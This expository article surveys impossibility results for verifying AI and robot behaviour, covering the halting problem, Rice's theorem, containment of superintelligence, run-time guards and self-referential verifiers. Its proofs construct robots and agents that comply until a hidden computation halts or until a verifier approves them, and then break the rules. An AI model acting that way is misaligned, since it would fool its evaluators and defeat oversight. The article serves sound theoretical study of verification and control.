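# Impossibility results for verifying interacting and learning AI systems

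## What it means to verify a deployed system's behaviour

Verifying a computer system means establishing that it meets a stated requirement. Engineers verify aircraft controls, railway signals and processor chips, and the spread of robots and software agents has raised the question of how to do the same for artificial intelligence (AI). Mathematical impossibility results limit what verification can achieve. Each is a proof that no verification procedure of a certain kind can judge every system correctly. How much such a result rules out in practice depends on its definitions of system, requirement and procedure.

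### Systems, runs and properties

Deployed AI systems usually keep interacting with their environment, unlike many textbook programs, which read an input, compute an answer and stop. A delivery robot in a hospital senses its surroundings, moves and senses again until someone switches it off. A software agent built on a large language model reads a message, calls a tool, reads the result and calls another. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, call such programs reactive systems. Their main job is to maintain an interaction with their environment, and they need never produce a final result. The word "system" covers the program and any memory and tools it uses. A robot that learns a quicker route from yesterday's trips is therefore still one system, and its actions today depend on yesterday's inputs.

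Suppose the hospital gives its robot two rules. It must never enter a marked zone around the scanner room, and it must answer every delivery request. To state these rules exactly, one needs a description of everything the robot might do. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, model a robot as one operational cycle that repeats without end. In each round the robot senses a situation $s$ and produces an action $b$, which may be to do nothing, and a fixed limit on the number of instructions per round ensures that it always responds. One possible history of the robot is then an endless sequence

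$$(s_0,b_0)(s_1,b_1)(s_2,b_2)\dots$$

This is a run. The behaviour of a robot $R$ is the set $L_R$ of all runs it can produce, over every sequence of situations it could meet. Most of those runs will never happen. If the system picks its actions partly at random, as language models usually do, the same inputs can lead to many different runs, and all of them belong to $L_R$.

What to record in a run is a modelling choice. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes two runs of an agent that answers questions about computer code. Both end in the same correct answer, but in one the agent makes no retrieval calls. The two runs look identical if only the answers are recorded, so a rule such as "look it up before answering" makes sense only if the run includes the tool calls.

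A property is a requirement on behaviour, defined formally as the set $L_P$ of runs that meet the requirement. A system satisfies the property if all its possible runs, $L_R$, are in that set ($L_R \subseteq L_P$), so it fails if even one possible run is bad, however improbable that run is. A property is non-trivial if some systems satisfy it and others do not. The zone rule is non-trivial because a robot that stays parked in the corridor satisfies it and one that drives in straight lines regardless of the markings does not.

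Properties of behaviour differ from properties of the program text. A simple algorithm can read the text and check whether the robot's program has fewer than ten thousand lines, contains a loop, or includes a certain library. (For a system built on a language model, the "text" includes the model's numerical weights, which an algorithm can count and compare just as easily.) Two programs with different texts can have exactly the same runs, and then they satisfy the same properties of behaviour. Sometimes a fact about the text settles a question about behaviour. For example, if the program contains no instruction that turns the wheels, the robot will not drive into the zone. But there is no general method for answering questions about behaviour from the text, and Rice's theorem, a classical result about programs, makes this precise.

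### Safety and liveness

The parked robot obeys the zone rule but is useless. Similarly, *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) mentions an air traffic control system that could keep the airspace free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft. A specification therefore has to require that some things happen as well as forbid others, and observing the system gives very different evidence about the two kinds of requirement.

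A safety property requires that something never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, give the standard definition. If a run $\sigma$ violates a safety property $P$, then some finite beginning of it, $\sigma_i$, is already past saving, since no continuation $\beta$ would bring it back into $P$:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

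The zone rule is a safety property. Once the robot has crossed the line, nothing it does later undoes the crossing, and a finite log is enough to show it. Lamport (2019) explains in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* that one can point to the place in the run where the violation occurred.

A liveness property requires that something eventually happens. Here every finite record $\alpha$, however discouraging, has at least one continuation that satisfies the property:

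$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

"Answer every request" is a liveness property if the rule sets no deadline. A nurse who has waited three hours has not yet observed a violation, because the robot may still answer. If the hospital changes the rule to "answer within ten minutes", it becomes a safety property, because a log showing ten minutes without an answer is enough to establish a violation. Adding a deadline is a simple way to make a requirement testable, but it also changes the requirement.

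Most real requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property $P$, let $S$ contain every run whose finite beginnings can all be continued to a run in $P$. This $S$ is a safety property. Let $L$ contain every run that is in $P$ or outside $S$. The runs in both $S$ and $L$ are exactly those in $P$. If a finite record has a continuation in $P$, that continuation is in $L$. If it has none, all its continuations are outside $S$ and therefore in $L$. Every finite record thus has a continuation in $L$, so $L$ is a liveness property.

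### Verifiers

A verifier is any procedure that judges whether a system satisfies a property. It may read the program, watch the system run, or both. It need not be an algorithm. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, consider an observer equipped with any deterministic module, "algorithmic or otherwise".

A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that violates the property, and complete if it approves every system that satisfies it. Each is easy to achieve alone. A hospital could have a sound verifier by refusing every robot, or a complete one by admitting every robot. Engineers often insist on soundness and accept incompleteness, because letting a dangerous robot into the building is worse than keeping a good one out. An ideal verifier would be sound, complete and certain to reach a verdict in finite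 time, but the best-known obstacle to building one predates robots and AI.

### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple abstract computer, now known as the Turing machine. It has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape divided into cells. At each step the machine reads the symbol in one cell, and the table determines which symbol to write there, whether to move left or right, and which of finitely many internal states comes next. A Turing machine can compute anything that a program in an ordinary programming language can. Since a table of rules is a finite piece of text, one machine can take another machine's table as input.

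The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. No algorithm can do this for every program and input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the usual proof, which goes as follows.

1. Suppose that some algorithm $H$ solves the problem. For any program $p$ and input $x$, it answers correctly, in finite time, whether $p$ halts on $x$.
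2. Use $H$ as a part in a new program $q$. The input to $q$ is a program $p$, and $q$ begins by running $H$ to find out whether $p$ halts when its input is $p$ itself.
3. If the answer is "halts", $q$ goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "does not halt", $q$ stops at once.
4. Now run $q$ with $q$ as its input. By construction, $q$ halts on $q$ exactly when $q$ does not halt on $q$. This is a contradiction, so $H$ cannot exist.

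A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every case. The standard example is the halting problem, and the proof is a diagonal argument. If an algorithm could decide halting, it could be used to build a program $q$ that takes any program as input, including $q$ itself, obtains the verdict on whether that program halts when given itself as input, and then does the opposite. The argument is called diagonal because of a table that lists all programs down the side and the same programs, as inputs, along the top, with each square recording whether the program halts on that input. The program $q$ reverses every entry on the diagonal, so its row cannot match any row in the table, which contradicts the assumption that the table lists all programs.

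Textbooks usually credit the theorem to Turing, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor this proof in his 1936 paper. Stephen Kleene gave the argument in 1952, and the name "halting problem" appeared in Martin Davis's 1958 book. Turing meant his machines to run forever, so they resemble a delivery robot more closely than the modern version does. He did prove that whether a machine will ever print a given symbol is undecidable. The hospital's question, whether the robot will ever enter the marked zone, has the same form.

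For each candidate algorithm, the proof constructs one program on which that algorithm fails. It implies nothing about how common such programs are, and programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop.

### Three questions

Discussions of these results often run together three questions that can have different answers.

If a property is undecidable for a class of systems, no single method can correctly determine whether each system in that class has the property.

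Undecidability does not bear directly on whether someone can prove a particular system correct. For one fixed robot and one fixed property, the correct verdict is either "yes" or "no", so a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is already right. The difficulty is knowing which. That requires a proof, which takes one line for the robot without wheel instructions.

Whether a finite test can determine if a system has a property depends on the property and on whether the tester can inspect the program. In a black-box test, the tester sees only inputs and actions. One recorded entry into the zone is enough to show that the robot is unsafe, but even a thousand trips without an entry don't prove it safe, because the robot may enter on the next trip.

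An example from *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows how much the answers can differ. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The robot could be programmed to work through the even numbers between deliveries and drive into the marked zone if it ever found an exception. It would then obey the zone rule exactly when the conjecture is true. There is no exception below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so the robot would pass any test that a hospital could run. Proving the robot safe would prove the conjecture. Mathematicians have not found a proof, but the undecidability of the halting problem does not rule one out. It is a fallacy to conclude that nobody can verify this system because no method verifies every system, or to treat a successful proof about one system as a general method.

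### Testing, proof, monitoring and certification

Engineers and regulators rely on four activities that support claims of different strength.

Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and observing the result. This shows how the system behaved in those runs. Fisher and colleagues stress that testing is not exhaustive and can never demonstrate the absence of bad behaviour. Any wider conclusion needs a further assumption, for example that the tests resemble the conditions of use.

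Formal proof supports a claim about all runs. For safety properties, Manna and Pnueli describe the basic method as a kind of induction. One shows that the requirement holds at the start and that no single action can break it. If the robot starts outside the zone and no permitted action carries it across the line, it never enters. Proving liveness requires a quantity that measures the distance to the desired event and keeps shrinking, such as the number of requests ahead of the nurse's in the queue. Fisher and colleagues note that many methods work on a mathematical model of the system, which is necessarily an abstraction, so someone still has to check the model against the real environment. The requirement can also be mistranslated into formal language, and then the proof does not show that the system follows the rule the hospital intended. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues,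 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which language models translated ordinary English into a formal planning language. Between 24.8 and 34.2 per cent of the translations kept the right meaning.

Run-time monitoring checks a run while it unfolds. As *Introduction to Runtime Verification* explains, it analyses a single execution, which makes it precise but limits its coverage. A monitor alone supports only the claim that this run has not broken the rule so far. A monitor that can also block actions supports a stronger claim. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves such a guarantee for a guard on an agent's tool calls: if the record so far complies with the specification and the guard allows another call, the longer record also complies. This is Manna and Pnueli's induction applied to the guard, so the engineer does not have to understand the agent. However,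 blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that the agent completes its task. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which guards stopped 94 per cent of unsafe actions by agents that handle transactions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and its result may not carry over to other kinds of agent.

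Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's determination that a system conforms to regulations, and they call the assessment legal rather than scientific. A certifier may draw on tests, proofs and monitoring records, but the certificate itself supports the claim that the system met a standard. No theorem prevents anyone from issuing a certificate, but the impossibility results matter when it states, or readers take it to mean, that every possible run of the system satisfies the property.

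### The arguments and their premises

The impossibility arguments are aimed at different verifiers, and each loses its force where its premise fails.

- Arguments from the halting problem and Rice's theorem assume that the systems can carry out any computation, with no limit on memory, and that the verifier is an algorithm which must be right about all of them.
- Arguments from self-reference assume that a system can obtain the verifier's verdict on itself, and act on it.
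- Arguments from Gödel's and Löb's theorems, which concern what a formal theory can prove about itself, assume that approval requires a proof within one fixed theory.
- Arguments from unbounded interaction assume that the tester sees only a finite stretch of a run that may go on forever.
- Arguments about several systems assume that what one system does depends on the others it meets.
- Arguments from learning and self-modification assume that the system goes on changing after the verdict.
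- Arguments from the cost of computation grant that memory and time are finite, and assume instead that the verifier must answer much faster than the system could run its course.

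## The halting problem and Rice's theorem applied to AI systems

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that almost every question about what a program does is undecidable, not only whether it stops.

### Rice's theorem

The theorem concerns programs of the textbook kind, which read a finite input and then either halt with an output or run forever. Such a program $p$ computes a partial function $\varphi_p$. The value $\varphi_p(x)$ is the output of $p$ on input $x$, and it is undefined if $p$ never halts on $x$. For Rice, a property is a set $\mathcal{P}$ of partial functions, and a program has the property if its function is in the set. The theorem is as follows:

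> If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm decides correctly, for every program $p$, whether $\varphi_p \in \mathcal{P}$.

The proof shows that an algorithm for deciding the property would also decide halting. Mathematicians call this kind of argument a reduction.

1. Suppose that an algorithm $D$ decides the property. Consider a program that loops forever on every input, and assume that it lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead, which $D$ decides equally well with its answers swapped.)
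2. Since the property is non-trivial, some program $b$ has it.
3. To find out whether a program $a$ halts on an input $i$, write a new program $t$. On any input $n$, $t$ first runs $a$ on $i$ and throws the result away. Then it runs $b$ on $n$ and gives whatever output $b$ gives.
4. If $a$ halts on $i$, then $t$ computes the same function as $b$, so it has the property. If $a$ runs forever on $i$, then $t$ never produces any output, just like the looping program, so it lacks the property.
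5. The answer of $D$ on $t$ therefore settles whether $a$ halts on $i$. No algorithm can settle this for every $a$ and $i$, so $D$ cannot exist.

$D$ only needs the text of $t$, which is easy to write down even if $a$ would run forever, so $D$ never has to run $t$.

Rice's theorem does not apply to facts about the program text, such as whether a machine's description has at most 100 states (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*).

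### Deciding whether a program will do harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply a similar reduction to superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted humans. They ask for an algorithm $\mathrm{Harm}(R,D)$ that decides whether a program $R$ with input $D$ will harm humans, where $D$ may be as complex as the state of the world. They suppose that someone has defined harm precisely, and that programs can call a routine, HarmHumans, which does harm and finishes in finite time. Their proof uses a program called HaltHarm. Its input is a Turing machine $T$ together with an input $I$ for that machine, and it does two things in order:

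1. It runs $T$ on $I$.
2. It calls HarmHumans.

Running $T$ harms nobody, because a simulated Turing machine only writes symbols on its own tape. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when it reaches the second step, which happens exactly when $T$ halts on $I$. An algorithm for $\mathrm{Harm}$ would decide the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containment is impossible to compute. They define containment as a control procedure that stops a program from acting whenever it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. The conclusion depends on the requirement to allow harmless programs to act, because a procedure that stops every program would prevent all harm.

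The proof uses one program and varies only its input. So even for a single, fully known program, there may be no algorithm that separates the inputs that lead to harm from those that do not. A certifier instead has to decide whether all possible runs of the program are harmless. This is easy for HaltHarm, because some Turing machines halt and so some of its runs are harmful. To get hard cases for the certifier, one has to write a particular $T$ and $I$ into the program text. Each pair then gives a separate program, which is harmless exactly when $T$ runs forever on $I$.

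The blog post *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023) applies the halting problem to language models. For each Turing machine and input, it describes a model that generates one harmless sentence about the machine's state after every step, and a sentence advocating violence if the machine halts. No algorithm can tell which of these models will ever advocate violence. These are toy models, though, and making a commercial language model behave this way would take substantial work.

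Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that the theorem covers only properties that depend solely on a program's inputs and outputs. Fox imagines a version of ChatGPT that takes a year to reply to any query. Its replies could be the same as the fast version's, but the delay would plausibly change our view of its intelligence. Any requirement with a limit on running time falls outside Rice's theorem, because adding useless loops to a program makes it slower without changing the function it computes. Containment may also fall outside the theorem, because a machine could write a secret on its tape and then erase it. Anyone watching the tape would learn the secret even though the output never contained it.

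This correction is fair, but it does not affect the proof about HaltHarm, which reduces halting directly to harm without using Rice's theorem. A requirement can also be undecidable even if it mentions something besides inputs and outputs. One example is the rule "never enter the zone, and have no comments in the code". Deleting a program's comments does not change what it does, so an algorithm that decides this combined rule could also be used to decide the zone rule.

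### Why robots need a separate proof

Robots run forever and, in Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's model, must respond within a fixed number of instructions in every cycle. The program $t$ from the proof of Rice's theorem runs $a$ on $i$ before it does anything else. If $a$ never halts on $i$, a robot running $t$ would freeze in its first cycle without responding, so $t$ is not a valid robot program.

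A question can be undecidable for a large class of programs and decidable for a smaller class inside it, so Rice's theorem leaves open whether some algorithm judges all robots correctly. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen point out that joining programs together, as $t$ joins $a$ to $b$, may not make sense for robots of different designs or brands.

They repaired the argument in two reports. In both, the robot runs the doubtful computation in the background, a little in every cycle, and keeps responding on time.

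### A robot that changes its behaviour if a machine halts

In the 2021 report, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann start with a program $\rho$ that makes a robot satisfy some property $P$. They also assume a set of alternative actions that would make the robot violate $P$. In the hospital, $\rho$ could be a delivery program that keeps out of the zone, and the alternative could be to drive in straight lines regardless of the markings. Let $M_x$ be the Turing machine that runs program number $x$ on the input $x$. The halting problem is undecidable even when each program receives only its own number as input. For each number $x$, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann construct a robot program $\tau_x$.

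1. At the start, $\tau_x$ sets a switch to "good" and stores the starting configuration of $M_x$ in memory.
2. In every cycle it senses and plans as $\rho$ does. If the switch is on "good", it takes the action that $\rho$ would take.
3. While the switch is on "good", it also advances $M_x$ by 100 steps and stores the new configuration. If $M_x$ has halted, it sets the switch to "bad".
4. Once the switch is on "bad", it takes the alternative actions.

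Since 100 steps is a fixed amount of work, every cycle still ends on time. If $M_x$ never halts, the switch never moves, and the robot behaves like $\rho$ forever. If $M_x$ halts after ten million steps, the robot delivers parcels faultlessly for 100,000 cycles, and from then on there are situations in which it breaks the rule. Hence

$$\tau_x \text{ always satisfies } P \iff M_x \text{ never halts.}$$

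An algorithm that judged every robot correctly would therefore solve the halting problem.

The change may come very late, so $P$ must be a property that the robot can still violate at that point. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann include this requirement in their definition of a non-trivial property, which is stricter than the usual one. They require that some compliant program exists whose actions can be replaced at the start of a later cycle, without interrupting the robot, so that the robot then violates $P$ with non-zero probability.

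### Regular properties and idle robots

The 2022 proof goes back to the ordinary meaning of non-trivial and does not alter the inside of a program. Instead, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen combine whole robots with an idle robot, one that responds to every situation by doing nothing. An idle robot can still compute internally. Here it simulates Turing machine number $e$ on the input $e$, a few instructions per cycle, and notices if the machine halts. There are two ways to combine it with another robot:

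- **Idle first.** The robot does nothing until the simulated machine halts, and then starts up as robot $N$.
- **Idle afterwards.** The robot works as robot $M$, with the simulation running in the background. If the simulated machine halts, the robot stops working and is idle from then on.

For the proof to work, a violation has to remain a violation when something else happened earlier. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call a property regular if it meets two conditions:

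1. If a run violates the property, it still does so after any finite period of idling is put in front of it.
2. If a run that consists entirely of idling violates the property, it still does so after any finite period of activity is put in front of it.

Let $P$ be regular and non-trivial, so some robot $M$ satisfies it and some robot $N$ does not. All idle robots behave alike, so either all of them satisfy $P$ or none does. If all do, the proof uses the "idle first" combination with $N$. If none does, it uses the "idle afterwards" combination with $M$. The hospital's two rules illustrate these cases.

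| | Never enter the zone | Answer every request |
|---|---|---|
| Does an idle robot comply? | Yes | No |
| Combined robot | Idles, then starts up as a robot that ignores the markings | Answers requests, then idles |
| If the simulated machine never halts | It idles forever and complies | It answers requests forever and complies |
| If the simulated machine halts | It can go on to enter the zone | It leaves later requests unanswered |

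In both cases, the combined robot satisfies $P$ exactly when the simulated machine never halts. An algorithm can therefore decide which robots satisfy a regular property only if that property is trivial. The theorem covers both safety and liveness properties.

Regularity excludes some non-trivial rules. Suppose the hospital requires that a robot not move during its first ten cycles. This rule is non-trivial because some robots satisfy it and some do not, but it is not regular, because adding ten idle cycles before a run that breaks the rule produces a run that complies. An algorithm can decide whether a robot satisfies the rule, at least if the robot does its own computing. The robot can sense only finitely many different situations, and each cycle is short, so the algorithm can try every possible sequence of ten situations. Rules that apply for as long as the robot is running, as most legal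 and ethical rules do, are usually regular.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen add that the set of compliant robots is not even confirmable, meaning that no general method can eventually show, by finite and checkable evidence, that a compliant robot complies. Halting is confirmable, because one can run the machine and wait for it to halt. If compliance were confirmable too, one could confirm that a machine never halts by building the combined robot and waiting for evidence that it complies. Running both searches at once would eventually determine whether any given machine halts, which is impossible.

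### Testing the premises

**Memory.** The theorem assumes that the stored configuration of the simulated machine may grow without limit. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann admit that this assumption is too strong in practice, even though modern robots may have many terabytes of memory. The 2022 report allows the robot to pass the simulation to outside computers instead, but data centres are also finite, so strictly speaking no physical robot meets the assumption. A computer with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states. If it runs for more than $2^n$ steps without outside input, it has repeated a state and will never halt, so its halting problem is decidable in principle. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a proposal by Melo and colleagues to make AI verifiable by restricting it to finite machines that always halt. However, a single kilobyte already allows about $10^{2466}$ states, which makes deciding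 halting this way hopelessly impractical. The theorem is best read as a result about designs that set no limit on memory.

**Composition.** The proof requires the class of programs to contain the combined robots. If a manufacturer submits only programs that fill in a fixed template of routes and speeds, those programs cannot contain a simulated Turing machine, and the proof does not apply. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann reply that without composition the programming framework would not be universal enough, and that systematic verification would be difficult in any case. The second claim is unconvincing, because restricting what programmers may write is a standard way to make verification easier.

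The premise is much more realistic for software agents that can write and run code. Someone could tell such an agent to run a certain program for 100 steps after every task, save the program's state, and do something forbidden if the program ever finishes. An agent that follows this instruction is effectively $\tau_x$. Putting a time limit on each piece of code does not help, since $\tau_x$ already runs within such a limit and resumes where it left off.

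**A verdict on every program.** The contradiction arises because the verifier has to answer "yes" or "no" for every robot in the class. It can be avoided if the verifier may answer "don't know" in difficult cases. A sound verifier that refuses every machine it cannot judge need not have the small but positive error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues say we must accept, even in the best case, when deciding whether a machine is harmful. Such a verifier turns away some harmless machines, and the theorem does not establish how many.

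**An algorithmic verifier.** Perhaps a more intelligent verifier, such as an advanced AI, could do what ordinary software cannot. Fox argues against this on physical grounds. As far as physicists know, any physical device, including a quantum computer, computes only functions that a Turing machine can also compute, if perhaps far more slowly. This is a hypothesis about nature, and nobody can prove it mathematically. If it is true, greater intelligence helps a verifier to judge more programs, and to judge them faster, without ever making it universal. (Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann have other proofs, about robots that consult their verifier, that do not need this premise.)

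### Arbitrary programs and particular programs

The main objection is that engineers do not work with arbitrary programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, sets this out in full. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is quite predictable, and researchers have proved far more complicated software correct, including an operating system. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers can prove things about the particular program they are working on, and they can write it so that the proof is easier. CSER adds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

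An online discussion, *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, contains the same objection with a stronger example. In some programming languages, such as Coq, every program that passes an automatic check is certain to halt. This is consistent with the undecidability of halting because the check also rejects some programs that would halt. One participant, who helped write CSER's response, says the impossibility argument "proves too much" because it would imply that nobody can show anything about any program.

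Alfonseca and colleagues state explicitly that the halting theorem leaves room for predictions about particular programs. Their argument depends on the further assumption that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any Turing machine, so that judging it amounts to judging arbitrary programs. CSER responds that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, because the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but we would hardly call people unpredictable in principle for that reason.

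Another weakness of the assumption is that a system that can run any program is not necessarily hard to verify. Web browsers run whatever code a page supplies, but they run it inside a compartment that is supposed to have no access to the user's files. If engineers prove that the compartment works, the files are safe whatever the code does. Similarly, a robot could simulate Turing machines without endangering anyone, provided that the results have no effect on its wheels. $\tau_x$ is difficult to verify because the result of the computation affects the robot's actions. This is easy to miss in statements such as Gumbau Mezquita's corollary that any non-trivial alignment property "of a Turing-complete AGI" is undecidable. The corollary is true of the whole class of such systems, but it does not follow for any one of them.

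CSER's objection is therefore logically correct, and it applies to the robot theorems as well. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann themselves recommend limiting which programs are allowed. The disagreement is about whether useful AI systems can belong to a class of programs restricted enough for proofs, and neither side has a theorem that settles it. Alfonseca and colleagues think that a superintelligence cannot. They note that formal verification works for highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, whereas a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty needs an unrestricted programming language and the state of the world as its input. CSER thinks that even an AI that surpasses people at all their routine tasks could do without arbitrary subroutines.

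### Trained networks

CSER's argument assumes that somebody chooses the program, but nobody writes the weights of a language model. Ordinary training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and does nothing to favour weights that make proofs easy. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann quote Charisi and colleagues, who consider full formal verification of autonomous systems "likely to be unrealistic", partly because of "non-symbolic components" such as neural networks. Alfonseca and colleagues also say that machine learning makes it harder to make assumptions about how a system will eventually behave.

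There is some evidence that hard cases can arise without deliberate effort. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss busy beavers, which are Turing machines that write as many symbols as possible for their number of states and then halt. In 2021 there were about 40 machines with only five states that researchers believed would run forever but could not prove to do so. Nobody had designed them to be difficult. They were simply left over when researchers worked through the possible machines. (An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024, so these particular machines did turn out to be provable.)

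Still, this reply to CSER only gives a reason to expect that trained networks are hard to verify. Rice's theorem does not imply that any given network is one of the hard cases. A network with fixed weights and an input of fixed size performs a finite calculation, so questions about its outputs are decidable, but answering them can take too much time or memory. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) lists several results of this kind. Verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. For one simplified kind of transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. As Großmann says, these are worst-case results and do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. Undecidability returns only when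 a network is part of a larger system whose memory can grow without limit, such as an agent that can keep creating files.

Engineers still choose the program around the network. They can let the network propose a route and have a short, hand-written program check it before the robot moves. To establish the zone rule, they then need accurate sensors, a reliable map and a proof about the short program, but no proof about the network's weights. This does not work if the hospital wants the robot to give sound medical advice, because no short program can tell good advice from bad. The reply from trained networks is therefore stronger for requirements about the quality of the network's output than for requirements that a simple check can enforce.

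### What the theorem rules out

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that their results rule out "ethical governors", which are modules that keep a robot from acting unethically while it operates. The undecidability theorem does not support this conclusion, because a governor evaluates the next action and can block it if unsure, so it never has to decide whether the whole program is ethical.

The theorem does rule out a universal pre-deployment checker. If a class of robots allows unlimited memory and the two combinations with an idle robot, then for any regular, non-trivial requirement, no algorithm can correctly decide in finite time, for every robot in the class, whether its program meets the requirement. A regulator therefore cannot commission such a checker, and any tool sold as one must restrict the programs it accepts, leave some of them undecided, or get some of them wrong. A regulator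 can still require manufacturers to supply a proof that each robot meets the requirement and refuse any robot without one, but some safe robots will then never be approved.

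## Systems that can consult their own verifier

Proofs based on the halting problem apply only to verifiers that are algorithms. They leave open whether a panel of experts, or some physical process that no computer can simulate, could judge every robot correctly. Other proofs assume that a system can obtain its verifier's verdict on it and act on that verdict, and some of these cover verifiers of any kind.

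### A robot that meets its double

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann prove such a result for robots that send messages to each other. They consider a checking module, which is any hardware or software that judges a single interaction. A robot $X$ is about to send a message to a robot $Y$. The module receives the programs of both robots, the internal state $q$ of $Y$ and the situation $Z$ that $Y$ is in. It then answers whether the message will satisfy the property $P$:

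$$\mathrm{Mod}(X,Y,q,Z)\in\{\text{yes},\text{no}\}$$

The module does not receive the message, so it has to work out from the programs what $X$ will send. It must answer in finite time, cannot answer "don't know", and always gives the same answer to the same inputs.

Suppose the hospital forbids its robots to direct each other into the marked zone. Let $\hat Z$ be the situation where a robot waits at the edge of the zone. Another robot can tell it to "stay out", which complies with the rule, or to "go in", which does not. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann call a property of interactions non-trivial if there is at least one situation where one message complies and another does not, whichever robots are involved.

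An additional technical condition is that in certain exceptional situations, such as those in an operating room or at a traffic light, a robot's message may depend only on the receiver's program, state and situation, and not on the sender's memory. $\hat Z$ must be one of these situations. Two robots with the same program will then send the same message to the same receiver, so the module does not need information about the sender's state.

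We can take any robot program, change what it does when it meets a robot $B$ in situation $\hat Z$, and call the new program $A$.

1. $A$ retrieves the program of $B$. (It does this only if that program is no longer than its own, so that a limited memory is enough. Otherwise it behaves as before.)
2. $A$ queries the module for $\mathrm{Mod}(B,B,q,\hat Z)$. This is the verdict on what a robot of $B$'s kind would send if it were in $A$'s place.
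3. If the answer is "yes, it would comply", $A$ sends "go in". If the answer is "no", $A$ sends "stay out".

This causes no problem for the module as long as $B$ runs a different program, because $A$ then only does the opposite of what another robot would do. But a hospital may well buy two robots with the same program. When they meet, $A$'s query becomes $\mathrm{Mod}(A,A,q,\hat Z)$, so the module has to predict what $A$ itself is about to send.

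| Module's answer about $A$ meeting $A$ | Message that $A$ sends | Does $A$ comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, it complies | "Go in" | No |
| No, it does not comply | "Stay out" | Yes |

The module is wrong in both cases, so no module judges every interaction correctly. The theorem covers all modules if the robots have no memory limit, but only those small and fast enough for a robot to use if memory is limited.

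The proof does not use the halting problem or depend on how the module reaches its answers, so van Leeuwen and Wiedermann can include modules that are not algorithms. The module could be an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers questions no algorithm can decide.

As Pérez-Acle shows, a verifier with an oracle for the halting problem could decide, for every ordinary program, whether it ever performs a forbidden action. It could not do the same for programs that consult the oracle themselves. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann have therefore dropped the premise that the verifier is an algorithm and assumed instead that the robots have access to it.

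If the module is an algorithm, it may fail by never answering. Suppose it works by simulating the robots. When it simulates $A$, it reaches the point where $A$ queries the module, so it has to simulate the module simulating $A$, and so on without end.

### A robot that waits for approval

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen consider a verifier that reads a robot's program, then connects to the robot and runs a finite trial. In each round, the verifier presents a situation of its choice and observes the robot's response. After the last round, it announces whether the robot satisfies the property. The robot can follow the verifier's progress, including the verdict.

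For every regular, non-trivial property, they construct a robot that complies unless it receives a "yes". The construction uses the same two combinations with an idle robot as their undecidability proof, but the verdict triggers the change instead of a Turing machine halting. For the zone rule, the robot stands idle until it receives a "yes", then starts up and ignores the markings. For the rule about answering every request, it answers requests until it receives a "yes", then stays idle.

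- If the verifier answers "yes", the robot can go on to break the rule, so the answer is wrong.
- If the verifier answers "no" after every trial it could have chosen, the robot never receives a "yes" in any run. It always complies, so the answer is wrong.

The verifier takes the robot's program as input and can determine exactly what the robot will do after each verdict, but this does not help, because the verdict determines whether the robot complies. The robot needs very little computing power. It does not simulate a Turing machine and its memory does not grow, so the objection that real robots have finite memory does not apply.

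One premise of the proof is that the verdict is the same whichever trial the verifier chooses. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen admit that this is a strong requirement, but it is harmless. Whether a robot satisfies a property depends on all its possible runs and not on the trial, so a verifier that is always correct must give the same verdict after every trial. The proof also works without the requirement, because if any trial ends in "yes", that verdict is wrong, and if none does, every "no" is wrong.

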